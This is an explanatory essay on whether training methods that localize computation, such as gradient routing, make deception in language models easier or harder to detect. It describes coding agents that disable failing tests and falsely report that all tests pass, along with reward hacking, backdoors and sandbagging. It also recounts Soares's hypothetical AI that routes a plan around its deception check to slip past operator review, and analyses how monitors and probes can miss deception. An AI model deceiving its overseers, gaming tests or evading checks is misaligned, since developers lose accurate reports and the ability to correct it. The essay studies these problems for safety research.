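# Does Training for Localized Computation Make Deception Easier or Harder to Hide?

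## What it means to localize computation and to hide deception

Localizing computation means training a neural network so that a chosen ability or behaviour sits in a small, known set of the network's components. Ordinary training doesn't let developers control where abilities end up, and they are often spread across much of the network. A developer who knew where an ability sat could inspect that part, monitor it while the model runs, or delete it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) argues that control over a few safety-critical properties, such as hazardous information and the capacity for deception, might be enough, even if nobody understands the rest of the network.

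However, training that gathers deception into one place could also make it less visible rather than more.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands, to get a failing test suite to pass. The agent can't fix two of the tests, so it disables them and reports that all tests pass. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from Transluce, describes a real session much like this. The agent wrote in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, but its summary to the user then listed the integration tests as converted, with a tick. Zhang had a language model judge about 4,800 sessions from a public dataset for this sort of overselling, and 1.8% of them contained a severe case.

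### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. The network's activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input. Its weights are the numbers it uses to compute them, and they stay the same from one input to the next. If a neuron computes 0.5*x* − 2*y*, then 0.5 and −2 are weights, and the result for a given *x* and *y* is an activation.

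Training changes a model's weights using gradients. The gradient for a weight is the rate at which the model's error changes as that weight increases. If raising a weight by 0.01 raises the error by 0.002, the gradient is 0.2, and the training step lowers the weight slightly. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers to every weight.

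Each layer has two parts. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block of neurons then works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites what came before. Each adds its result to a running total, the residual stream, so that

*x*(next layer) = *x*(this layer) + attention output + neuron output.

Every layer reads from this shared stream and writes back into it. In the coding agent, an early layer might write something like "this test has a skip marker" into the stream, and a much later layer might use it when the model composes its report.

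A *unit* is any component that a researcher can point to, such as a neuron, an attention head, or an added module. Most units do more than one job. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review of research on reverse-engineering networks, reports that single neurons respond to several kinds of feature and that attention heads also have multiple roles. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature a pattern spread over many of them. Two neurons can hold three features if the three patterns point 120 degrees apart. Reading one feature then also picks up −½ of any other active feature, which does little harm if the features rarely occur together. The review calls superposition a hypothesis and leaves open whether it is true or just useful.

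A circuit is a set of connected units that carry out one behaviour. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes one that closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron responds to quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head carries the second neuron's signal to the place where the string ends.

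Researchers check that a proposed circuit is the real one mostly by ablation, which means setting units to zero or to their average value to see what the network can no longer do. Gao and colleagues froze everything outside their circuits at its average value, and the network could still perform the tasks. When they removed only the circuits, performance dropped severely.

A linear probe takes much less work to build and run. It takes the activations *h* at one point in the network and computes a weighted sum, *s* = *w*·*h* + *b*, where *w* and *b* are learned from labelled examples. To build one for the coding agent, a researcher would record the residual stream during a thousand true test reports and a thousand false ones, fit *w* and *b* to separate the two groups, and flag any new report whose score *s* passes a threshold. The weakness, as Sharkey and colleagues stress, is that a probe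 finds correlations, so it can score well on activations that have no causal connection to the output. A probe trained to detect lies about tests might instead detect skipped tests, and it would then also flag an agent that admits to skipping them.

### What counts as deception

Deception here means output intended to make someone believe something the model itself represents as false. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) uses a nearly identical definition, adapted from the psychology of human lying. The definition requires both that the model hold the relevant information in some form and that its output be intended to influence what the reader believes.

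Some researchers drop both conditions. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), for example, counts as deception any output that systematically produces or maintains false beliefs in its recipients. This is sensible for measuring harm, since a developer can be misled whether or not the conditions are met. It doesn't work for asking where deception sits inside a network, because a purely behavioural definition leaves open whether the network contains anything to locate.

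Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses two coins to show that a system can produce a deceptive output without a deceptive mechanism. One coin determines whether the system trades on insider information, and the other determines whether it admits to the trade. A quarter of the time, the system trades and denies it. The transcript then reads as a lie, but the denial was not chosen for its effect on anyone, and there is no deception circuit to find.

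*Honest error* is the most common thing to mistake for deception. The coding agent might have misread a log, or never noticed that its edit disabled two tests. Measured rates of false reports by agents are high, but they don't separate honest error from deception. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 real work reports. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), agents were asked to review sets of files. When an agent left some files unopened, it hid or flatly denied the gap in its final report 80.4% of the time. Smyth and colleagues compare the report with the agent's own record of what it opened, and deliberately infer nothing about intent. The rubric for severe cases in *Measuring coding agent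 misalignment in the wild* comes closer to separating error from deception. It excuses an agent that had some basis for its mistake, and treats a report as flagrant if the agent had already identified it as false in its own reasoning.

*Hazardous knowledge* is a body of content, whereas deception is a relation between what a model represents and what it tells people, and can involve any content. A model that openly explains how to make a virus more dangerous when asked is a serious problem, but it isn't deceptive. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) explicitly excludes harmful but open help from its count. In the coding agent, the relevant knowledge is how to skip a test, which programmers often need. Deleting it would stop this lie but also make the agent worse at its job.

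A *backdoor* is behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. Suppose an attacker had trained the agent to write "all tests pass" whenever a repository's name contains a certain word. The sentence would be false, but the agent might be producing it by reflex. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a model with training to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice, and they doubt that it is trying to get Alice to believe anything. They compare such cases to a dog that has learned to whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who plainly isn't fooled, it is probably running a habit. The same check would work on the coding agent: show it a developer who has already seen the disabled tests, and see whether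 the report changes. (A planted behaviour can of course also be a deceptive one. The trigger alone doesn't settle it.)

*Reward hacking* means earning a high training score in a way the developer did not intend. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) lists altering the tests instead of writing code that satisfies them as a standard example. In the running example, disabling the two tests is the reward hack, and saying that everything passes is the deception. An agent could disable the tests and admit it, or do honest but unfinished work and lie about it. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, scores the two separately. It treats a claim that tests pass, when the record contains no passing run, as a reporting problem, which is not enough by itself to classify the run as reward hacking.

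This definition is demanding, and experiments rarely meet it. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers currently lack the examples they would need, which anyone could confidently label as strategic deception or honesty. Most work on localizing computation has therefore used something easier to label, such as a topic, a backdoor or a reward hack. Those results may well carry over to deception, but each needs a further argument to show that it does.

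### Hidden from whom?

Suppose the coding agent really is deceiving the developer. "Hidden" could then mean at least three things.

Hiding deception could mean hiding it from people who read what the model writes, as when a developer sees "all tests pass" and moves on. People can also read the model's reasoning text, so by this standard the agent in Zhang's example hid its deleted test poorly.

It could also mean hidden from a detector that reads activations, so that a probe would give the false report much the same score as an honest one. Deception can be better hidden in the first sense than in this one. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a safety report on one of its models, describes an example. Early versions of the model occasionally took forbidden actions and covered them up. In some episodes, the outputs and reasoning text left it unclear whether the model was aware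 of deceiving anyone. The activations were considerably less ambiguous, since features associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active.

Finally, "hidden" could mean hidden from a researcher who is searching for the circuit. In that case, nobody can tell which units produce the false report, so nobody can remove them. A probe that fires doesn't help much because, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, the activations it responds to may be a by-product. Ablation can also mislead, because networks sometimes contain backup units that take over when the main ones are switched off. A researcher might ablate the right attention head, see the lie continue, and wrongly conclude that the head wasn't involved.

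A single change to a model can make deception easier to find by one method and harder to find by another. Suppose the coding agent's decision to misreport leaves traces all along the residual stream, from layer 10 to layer 40. A probe at almost any of those layers could pick up some signal, but a researcher looking for the circuit would struggle, because thousands of units each contribute a little. Now suppose that, with different training, the same decision takes place inside one small module at layer 38, and only the finished conclusion leaves it. The researcher can easily switch the module off and see whether the agent starts to mention the disabled tests. The probe at layer 10 has lost its signal completely, and a probe inside the module would work only if someone knew to put it there. The developer reads the same false sentence in both cases, so the change makes the deception neither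 easier nor harder for them to detect.

That case is made up, and real networks may not behave so neatly. But it shows why we can't test the claim that "localization makes deception easier to find" until we specify who is looking, with which tool, and where.

### Localizing on purpose

Researchers have three main ways to localize computation. Gradient routing, from Cloud and colleagues, uses labels on the training data to control which parts of the network each example can update. Weight-sparse training, from Gao and colleagues, forces most weights to zero, so each neuron keeps only a few connections. The oldest approach adds a separate module for a task or subject and confines the learning for it to that module.

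Routing and added modules both give the developer a *designated region*, meaning units chosen in advance to hold the ability. Weight sparsity tends to make circuits smaller and easier to trace, but it doesn't let the developer choose where they form, so someone still has to find them.

Training for localized computation should be compared with ordinary training. Suppose two coding agents are equally capable and equally inclined to lie about disabled tests, but only one was trained for localized computation. The first question is whether a monitor, meaning any detector that reads outputs or activations, is more or less likely to flag a false report from that agent. The second is whether a researcher can more easily find the units that produce the lie and remove them without badly damaging the agent's ability to program, or whether the deception only appears to be located where the developer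 meant to put it.

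## The case that localization exposes deception

The researchers who make this case worry that punishing deception may teach a model to hide it. Suppose a developer penalizes the coding agent whenever a grader catches a false test report. The agent might stop lying, or it might keep the ability and stop using it only where the grader checks. Alex Turner, who developed gradient routing with Cloud and colleagues, raised this problem in a 2024 talk on the method. He said his team lets the capability develop but tries to "control where it happens" in the network.

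### Routing one update

A network consists of small calculations connected by edges, which carry each result to the later calculations that use it. In gradient routing, Cloud and colleagues multiply the gradient that backpropagation sends back along each edge by a weight *α* that depends on the example. An *α* of 1 leaves the gradient unchanged, 0 blocks it, and a negative value reverses it, which trains the units behind that edge to do worse on the example.

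Write *g*(*v*) for the routed derivative of the loss *L* (the error that training tries to reduce) with respect to a calculation *v*, on example *i*. Starting from *g*(*L*) = 1 and working backwards,

*g*(*v*) = Σ *α*ᵢ(*v*→*u*) · *g*(*u*) · ∂*u*/∂*v*,

where the sum runs over every calculation *u* that uses *v* directly. If every *α* is 1, this is the ordinary chain rule. The forward pass doesn't involve *α* at all, so every part of the network still contributes to the output.

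In code, the method needs about one extra line per layer:

`x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()`

Here `act` is the layer's output and `mask` holds the *α* values for this example. `detach()` returns its input unchanged but makes backpropagation treat it as a constant. The two terms add up to `act` whatever the mask, so the mask changes the gradient on the backward pass without changing what the next layer receives.

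Suppose a network has two regions of one neuron each, an ordinary region A and a designated region B. Each neuron multiplies the input by its incoming weight. The network then multiplies each result by that neuron's outgoing weight and adds the two products. The incoming weight is 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B, and both outgoing weights are 1, so an input of 1 gives an output of 0.7. The correct output is 1.7, the loss is half the squared error, and a developer has labelled this example for region B.

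The gradient at the output is 0.7 − 1.7 = −1. Both incoming weights therefore have a gradient of −1. Each outgoing weight has a gradient of −1 times its neuron's activation, which gives −0.5 for A and −0.2 for B. With a learning rate of 0.1, the training step subtracts a tenth of each gradient.

| | Before | Ordinary step | Gradient blocked at A's activation | Gradient blocked at A's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
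| A, incoming weight | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, outgoing weight | 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1 |
| B, incoming weight | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B, outgoing weight | 1 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Output | 0.7 | 0.936 | 0.831 | 0.806 |
| Output with B deleted | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.525 | 0.5 |

After the ordinary step, more than half of the improvement is in A and remains when B is deleted. Blocking the gradient at A's activation, as Cloud and colleagues did in 2024, cuts A's gain from 0.13 to 0.025. Some gain remains because the gradient reaches A's outgoing weight before it reaches the mask. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) removes this remaining gain by computing all the gradients normally and then zeroing the ones for A's weights. This also disturbs the rest of the network less, because earlier layers still receive their usual gradients.

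Routing controls where learning happens, which isn't quite the same as controlling where computation happens, because both regions contribute to every output. Both regions also learn from any unlabelled example. Much of the case for exposure depends on this, as do some of the problems with that case.

### Splitting a code for digits

Cloud and colleagues tested the idea on an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and rebuilds the input from that code. Their autoencoder turned each image of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the top 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the bottom 16.

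To check the split, they trained a separate decoder on each half of the code to rebuild all ten digits, without changing the code itself. The decoder given only the bottom half couldn't draw the digits 0 to 4. It produced nearly the same image for all of them, with an average error per pixel of 0.32, compared with 0.08 on the digits 5 to 9. The bottom half therefore probably contains little information about the digits 0 to 4.

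I̶t̶ is a demanding check, because these decoders were three-layer networks and could have picked up patterns that a linear probe would miss.

It also tests whether deception is absent outside the designated region. An overseer needs to know this because finding deception inside the region is worth much less if there is more of it elsewhere.

Routing produced the split only in combination with an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the numbers in the code and so pushes unneeded ones toward zero. With penalties but no routing, the bottom half had an error of 0.13 on both groups of digits. Routing with no penalties also failed to separate the groups. Routing wasn't strictly necessary, since an autoencoder trained only on the digits 5 to 9, with an L1 penalty, came fairly close to the same split (an error of 0.27 on the digits 0 to 4 and 0.11 on 5 to 9). Routing helped somewhat in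 a harder version, where the bottom half could also learn from the digits 0 to 4. With a stronger penalty on that half, the errors were 0.23 and 0.13, a partial split.

The most telling control was an autoencoder trained only on the digits 5 to 9, without routing or penalties. It encoded 0 to 4 just as well, with an error of 0.08 on both sets, presumably because all ten digits share the same curves and strokes. Cloud and colleagues accept that separating such entangled digits is "unnatural" and took a specific setup and heavy penalties. A false test report and a true one probably have more in common than a 3 and an 8 do.

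### Routing one word

Cloud and colleagues routed the gradients for a single token, "California", in a 20-layer language model with 303 million parameters. Whenever "California" was the next token to predict, they blocked the gradient on all but one dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. They left the gradients for all other tokens unchanged.

After training, the researchers ranked the vocabulary by how closely each token's output weights lined up with that dimension. Variants of "California" came first, followed by Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Florida. The top 300 also include Yosemite, Schwarzenegger and almonds, along with oddities such as "villain" and "timeout". They could also steer the model by adding −30 to the dimension after layer 10, which made the model write about California and other states without any prompting. One sample began, "The California wine industry is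 the third largest industry in Florida."

So one routed word drew in many related words that nobody had routed. However, neither the ranking nor the steering shows that the other dimensions contain no information about California. The ranking may also arise because language models tend to give similar words similar output weights, so any direction that strongly favours California would probably favour Oregon somewhat.

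### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues' own explanation is absorption, which they propose as a hypothesis in three steps:

1. Routing a limited set of examples to a region creates features there that are useful for a broader task.
2. Those features take part in the network's predictions on related examples that nobody routed, and reduce the error on them.
3. With less error left to correct, the network doesn't learn the same features elsewhere.

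The two-region network shows how this could work. Suppose more labelled examples have trained B until the output is 1.6, while A's weights are still 0.5 and 1. The next example is similar but unlabelled, so both regions can learn from it. The gradient at the output is only −0.1, and A's incoming weight rises by 0.01. If the unlabelled example had come first, that weight would have risen by 0.1.

A still learns a little, so B's head start reduces leakage but doesn't stop it. The calculation also assumes that the unlabelled example activates B as strongly as the labelled ones did. For deception, most of the uncertainty is about whether that assumption holds, because a module that has learned from lies about disabled tests might not respond when the agent lies about files it never opened.

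Absorption also requires the designated region to be active when the model processes an unlabelled example. An earlier design called DEMix gives each subject its own block of neurons and runs only one block per layer at a time. Unlabelled examples go through the general block, which can't use what the specialist block has learned and so has to learn it again. Cloud and colleagues found no absorption with DEMix, which fits their account.

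More direct evidence is mixed. Shilov and colleagues measured gradient sizes in a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, with some attention heads and neurons set aside for Spanish. Unlabelled Spanish stories mainly updated the Spanish units, as absorption predicts. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, did not see a strong separation of that kind in exploratory experiments on reward hacking, and they call their evidence for absorption weak. They also point out that an unlabelled example can change the ordinary weights less either because the whole update is smaller, since the network already predicts the example well, or because a smaller share of the update reaches those weights. They use "absorption" only for the second case, whereas the three steps above cover both.

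Nardo (2025), in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, describes the designated region as a path of least resistance, because a network that can already draw on knowledge there has no pressure to store a second copy elsewhere. One commenter doubted this because gradients also flow back through the designated region into earlier layers, which might gradually learn the same material. The commenter gave about a 63% chance that the network as a whole would still significantly learn the unwanted behaviour. Experiments can settle this, and the answer probably depends on how much of the unwanted material goes unlabelled.

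### What an overseer would gain

For the coding agent, a team could collect training sessions in which the final report contradicts the log and route their updates to an added module. All other sessions, including any with lies nobody noticed, would update the whole network. After training, the overseers would know to look for deception in the added module.

The most immediate benefit of localization would be that researchers have less of the network to search. *Selective modularity*, a 2025 research agenda from members of the gradient routing team, calls this "targeted transparency". If a task's updates go only to one region, that region should contain information needed for the task, so researchers can start there instead of searching thousands of units. The agenda adds that a failed attempt would also be informative, because if a team can't separate a feature on purpose, ordinary training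 is unlikely to have separated it by chance. The 2024 experiments showed, at least for digits, that training can put information in a known region. They didn't test whether researchers can then work out what that region is doing faster than they could in an ordinary network.

Absorption matters so much to the argument because a known location in the model would be of limited use if it held only the lies that the team had already caught. Cloud and colleagues tested absorption and found, for example, that routing removed a story topic better than filtering the data did when many of the stories had no label. But they tested it only on topics, words and simple goals in a toy world, not on deception. *Selective modularity* lists as an open question whether absorption extends to features that seem different in kind.

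The argument about incentives is, I think,

 the strongest part of the case. When developers put a detector's verdict into the training score, training can produce behaviour that satisfies the detector without being honest, a failure known as Goodharting. *Selective modularity* compares this to a teacher who can catch only some of the students who cheat. If the teacher punishes those students during the midterms, the class has a reason to cheat less visibly. If the teacher waits and uses what the midterms revealed to secure the final exam, that reason is weaker, though more cheating goes on in the meantime. With routing, a label on a false report changes which weights learn from it and leaves its score alone, so a lie that escapes the label earns no more than one that doesn't. Cloud and colleagues tested this in a small gridworld, and Ward and colleagues have since used a monitor in the same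 way on language models that reward hack.

Routing removes only the incentive to fool the detector. If users give higher ratings to agents that say all tests pass, training still fully rewards an agent for saying so when they don't. Supporters accept this because they plan to remove the lying after training.

That plan depends on ablation, which would also test whether the module produces the lies. The 2024 paper tested ablation more than anything else, with useful but mixed results. In its largest language model, deleting a region meant for virology at first raised the error on ordinary text slightly more than on virology, and the expected difference appeared only after some retraining. This is not very surprising, because the region also learns from unlabelled data and can learn things that the rest of the network needs. Shilov and colleagues reduce the problem by setting the region to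 zero whenever the network trains on data they are confident is ordinary.

Cloud and colleagues distinguish a *capability*, the processing that a behaviour requires, from a *disposition*, the processing that determines whether the behaviour occurs. The coding agent needs to understand tests and write reports whether or not it lies, so the natural target for overseers to remove is its disposition to misreport. Cloud and colleagues speculate that dispositions are easier to localize than capabilities but harder to remove cleanly. Once the module is gone, other parts of the network have to handle the situations it used to handle, and they may do it badly. General retraining could repair the damage, but it could also bring the disposition back.

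Finally, the region could serve as an alarm. If it becomes strongly active while the agent writes its report, a monitor could hold the report for a person to check. Nardo also suggests weakening a region gradually. For instance, overseers could reduce a model's knowledge of how people evaluate it and see whether its behaviour changes, which might reveal sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Nardo cites the California experiment as a precedent, although that experiment added a fixed amount to one dimension rather than gradually weakening anything.

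Cloud and colleagues only proposed the alarm. They didn't measure in their 2024 experiments how often a region is active when it should be inactive, and routing alone doesn't keep it inactive. A module that has also learned from thousands of honest sessions may well be active during honest reports.

### Labelling a lie

Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on which data they route, where and how strongly, and that they found it hard to balance removal against general performance. They expect that simple attempts to give many concepts their own regions would lead to high training loss. They also note that their reinforcement learning experiment used a toy setting and relied on the network still behaving coherently after ablation, which larger systems may not do.

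Scale has become less of an objection since then. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 5 billion parameters with removable modules for subjects such as virology. In a test with half the labels missing, their method isolated the subjects better than filtering did. Anthropic collaborated on the work but had not applied it to its production models when the results came out in July 2026. Ward and colleagues have routed reward hacks, which are closer to deception than virology is, in reinforcement learning on models of up to 8 billion parameters. They warn that the method can fail when what a module learns from detected hacks doesn't carry over to undetected ones.

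Labeling is a harder problem. In the 2024 language experiments, the researchers chose what to route one token at a time and ignored the surrounding text. That works for "California", but not for "all tests pass", whose truth varies between sessions. *Selective modularity* notes that whether a sentence is honest also depends on the model's beliefs. A team that routes every false report will therefore route honest errors along with lies, and the module may end up representing mistakes in general.

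The agenda suggests that a classifier, a linear probe or another language model could supply the labels. But then the team needs a deception detector before it can train the network that is supposed to make deception easier to detect. This isn't quite circular, because if absorption works, the detector can miss many lies as long as the ones it catches are similar enough to the rest. Still, relying on a detector makes the case for exposure weakest for the lies that least resemble anything an overseer has caught.

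A less direct plan avoids labelling lies. Deceiving overseers usually takes some knowledge of them, and Cloud and colleagues worry about a research assistant that uses its understanding of human psychology to aim for good ratings instead of accuracy. *Selective modularity* proposes removing what a model knows about its own training and evaluation, so that it has more trouble gaming them. Text about these topics is much easier to label than lies are. A capable model might work out the missing facts from its context, as the agenda concedes, but having to do so would make it less effective and easier to monitor. The coding agent is a hard case for this plan because it needs to know very little about its overseers to write "all tests pass". Most of what it does need to know, such as that developers want their tests to pass, also makes it useful.

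## The case that localization leaves deception better hidden

No single author seems to have made this whole case. Its parts come mostly from work on other questions, such as whether developers can train deception away or whether anyone can find it by studying a network's internals. Applied to localization, they raise the worry that the designated region will hold the kinds of deception that overseers already recognize, while other kinds occur elsewhere in the network and fewer people look for them.

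### A plan made of ordinary steps

*Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a hypothetical AI that is helping to build something like a bacterium with a diamond-like shell. The AI sends instructions to a human-run laboratory. The AI's developers have trained it against every hint of deception, and an internal check stops any reasoning that comes close to deceiving someone.

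One day the AI prepares a longer batch of instructions than it has ever sent. To look for problems, it simplifies the plan and searches the simple version for flaws, a method that has worked well lately. It finds that long messages tend to delay the lab, that the delays grow faster than the messages do, and that on this trend there is more than a 1% chance of the lab locking up for 200 years. The delays actually happen because the operators read long messages before approving them, and sometimes throw them out. The AI doesn't know this because its developers kept it from remembering their interruptions.

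The AI can't consider how to avoid the operators' review, since the check would stop that thought, but it can still investigate what causes delays. It learns that novelty matters as well as length, and that delays correlate with the style of questions the operators have been asking that day. Then the reasoning stalls, because the next step would be about the operators. Another part of the AI, which watches for stalls, translates the problem into a graph with a goal to reach, as it might with any stuck problem. The operators become points in the graph, and how carefully each one checks becomes a number on a line. A brute-force search finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen or so much smaller requests first.

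The internal check never fires, because it has never had to deal with graphs. Developers could extend it to graphs, but Soares thinks this might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or solve network routing problems.

He calls the story unlikely and far too specific. The argument behind it is more general, and it has roughly four premises:

1. A capable AI needs general methods, such as simplifying a problem, restating it in other terms, and looking for a way around an obstacle.
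2. For many goals that an AI might have, misleading its overseers would help. This is a fact about the AI's situation, so it stays true whatever developers remove from the AI.
3. General methods find and use helpful facts of every kind, including this one.
4. Checks against deception catch the forms that developers trained them to catch. A check wide enough to catch every restatement of a deceptive plan would also block the general methods.

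If all four are true, a sufficiently capable AI can arrive at a deceptive plan through steps that each look harmless and are useful elsewhere.

Suppose the coding agent writes its final report by drafting several versions and sending the one it predicts the user will accept without further questions. It chooses error messages and variable names in the same way. After disabling two tests, it sends the version that says "all tests pass." This probably counts as deception, but the agent uses the same units for all its other choices. Ablating them would stop the lie, but the agent would also lose its ability to choose what to write.

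Timing may be a bigger problem for gradient routing. Soares points out that a network can learn general methods slowly, over many innocent tasks, and then quite suddenly combine them to deceive. The training data might then contain no example of that deception to label and route, and the lies that a team did label might be too different from it for absorption to help. He also mentions an AI that gets around its own checks by writing a second AI without them, which isn't in itself deceptive. Similarly, if a coding agent asked another model to write its report, the lie would be produced outside the agent's own network, where no designated region could hold it.

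No experiment supports this story, and it assumes that the internal check is much cruder than the rest of the AI. An AI that cared about honesty could use all of its intelligence to stay honest. For example, it could translate the finished plan back out of the graph and consider what the plan would do to the operators. Soares agrees that an AI would be safe in this respect if deceiving people didn't serve its goals. He doubts that developers can produce such an AI by penalizing deception whenever they see it, and localization alone doesn't change an AI's goals either.

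The story differs from localization in another way. The AI takes a detour through the graph because its training has closed the direct path, whereas routing leaves that path open. During training, a routed model can deceive people through the designated region, so it has less reason to develop a detour. Once overseers delete the region, the model is in much the same position as the AI in the story, with the direct path gone and the reason to deceive still there. So the argument counts more heavily against removing a deception module than against leaving it in place and watching it.

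### Proving a negative

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda argues against a view he used to hold. According to that view, overseers should look inside models because a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but would have much more trouble faking its internal processing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made an optimistic case of this kind, suggesting that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and find out what dangerous knowledge a model has.

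Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, thinks that looking inside a model is about as seriously flawed as reading its outputs. The tools make errors and miss features. Researchers have no independent record of what a network is doing, so they can't easily check their explanations. Most of the best results come from toy models or outdated ones, and a clever enough model might learn to arrange its computation so that particular tools can't read it.

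The problem that matters most for localization is that of proving a negative. Researchers can find evidence that a network contains a deception circuit, but if they search and find nothing, they may simply have missed it. Nanda doesn't know whether they would need to understand 90% of the network or 99.99%. His standard for high reliability is something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he doesn't expect current lines of research to reach it for systems far more intelligent than people. (He isn't very confident in this forecast, particularly if AI systems end up doing most of the research.)

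Localization gives researchers a place to start looking for deception, but helps much less with showing that there is none. A team that has routed thousands of labelled lies into a module still has to rule out deception everywhere outside that module, which is nearly the whole network.

The size of that problem depends partly on what deception looks like inside a network. Nanda suspects that models have some clean structure and a long, messy tail of odd heuristics and special cases. He guesses that important capabilities, including deception, are in the clean part. If he is right, a designated region has a good chance of holding most of what matters. But AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that any simplified account of a model loses edge cases and that safety depends on them, which is a reason to worry about the tail. For example, the coding agent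 might misreport test results only for one unusual testing tool, a habit too rare for anyone to have labelled.

Nanda still thinks interpretability is worth doing. Linear probes take little enough compute to run all the time, and a probe that fires can trigger a check that takes more, such as a second language model reading the first one's reasoning. "I have become a big convert to probes," he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization. Researchers could also use interpretability to change whether a model believes it is being tested, which would make the test harder to game, or to investigate a strange incident, such as a model putting vulnerabilities into critical code. Even an inaccurate method is useful if it makes different mistakes from the other methods.

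Nanda has given up the hope of understanding models completely. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast, reports that he considers the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead". In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, Nanda said his team now prefers work that it can check against concrete tasks on current models. He cited Anthropic research on whether a Claude model can tell that it is being tested, in which adding a direction to the activations worked better than more complex methods.

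An earlier and harsher essay, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argues that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. It considers this especially true of countering deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. This is a useful challenge to localization too. Even if a routed coding agent is easier to inspect than an ordinary one, a team might catch more false reports by spending the same money on comparing reports with logs.

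A designated region may still be useful. If safety is a portfolio of imperfect methods, as Nanda sees it, an easily obtained signal from a known place could be well worth having. The danger is in treating that signal as more than one imperfect method among several.

### How localization could make things worse

Soares and Nanda give reasons to think that deception could survive localization. There are also at least four ways that localization itself could make deception harder to detect than it would be in an ordinary network.

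**Deception that the designated region doesn't capture may end up somewhere harder to interpret.** The region has limited capacity and learns only what resembles the labelled examples. If other kinds of deception still improve the training score, the rest of the network has to learn them in units that already serve other functions. *Selective modularity* describes a design choice that could cause this. Keeping a module's gate mostly shut makes the module less damaging to delete, but the module can't absorb anything while the gate is shut. Weight-sparse training may displace features in a similar way.

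**A labelled unit may encode information that its label doesn't mention.** Researchers label a unit by what they meant to put in it or what they have seen it do, and nothing in training generally keeps other information out. An overseer monitoring a unit labelled "test failed" might miss that it also tracks whether anyone is likely to open the log.

**A broad detector may miss a strong signal in a few units.** A detector that adds up small differences across the network might detect a decision to misreport if it changes thousands of activations slightly. But if the decision changes only three neurons, almost all the activations the detector reads will look normal.

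**A known address may end the search too early.** This could happen even if the network is no harder to read than before. Suppose overseers think there is a 20% chance that their coding agent has a tendency to deceive. They watch the designated region for a month, and it stays quiet. Let *p* be the chance they started with and *q* the chance that the region would have become active if the agent did have the tendency. Assuming that the region always stays quiet in an honest agent, the chance of deception is now

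*p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*).

If *q* is 90%, the chance has fallen from 20% to about 2.4%, but if *q* is 50%, it is still about 11%. The overseers see the same quiet month in both cases. If they believe *q* is 90% when it is really 50%, they will put the risk at less than a quarter of what it is.

They would have trouble measuring *q*. The obvious method is to test the region on known lies, but those lies will probably resemble the ones the team labelled for training, so the region will look better at detecting lies than it is. Smith and colleagues describe a shortage of clear examples, which makes this worse. A linear probe has the same problem, but it doesn't come with a claim that deception is located in one part of the network, so it gives people less reason to stop looking in the other parts.

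Suppose a team has 100 hours for an audit. It might spread them over every layer of an ordinary network, but spend 90 of them on the module in a routed one. Deception outside the module would be no harder to spot for anyone who looked there, but the team would have only 10 hours to look. It could fix this by searching the rest of the network as thoroughly as before, though it would then lose most of the saving in effort that made the module attractive.

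### What defenders can say

Much of this also applies to ordinary networks. Their units already carry several features each, and they contain computation that nobody can read. Defenders of localization can fairly ask for evidence that it makes either problem worse. They can also repeat that routing doesn't reward a model for fooling the detector, which is a good reply to the worry that the model will actively hide its deception. That reply is weaker when deception ends up outside the region by accident, because it never resembled the labelled examples.

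*Selective modularity* also partly answers the problem of proving a negative. It calls for safety properties that developers can check before they release a model, and one such check is a relearning test. Researchers delete the region, briefly retrain the model on the removed material, and measure how quickly the ability returns. If it returns slowly, the rest of the network probably contained little of it.

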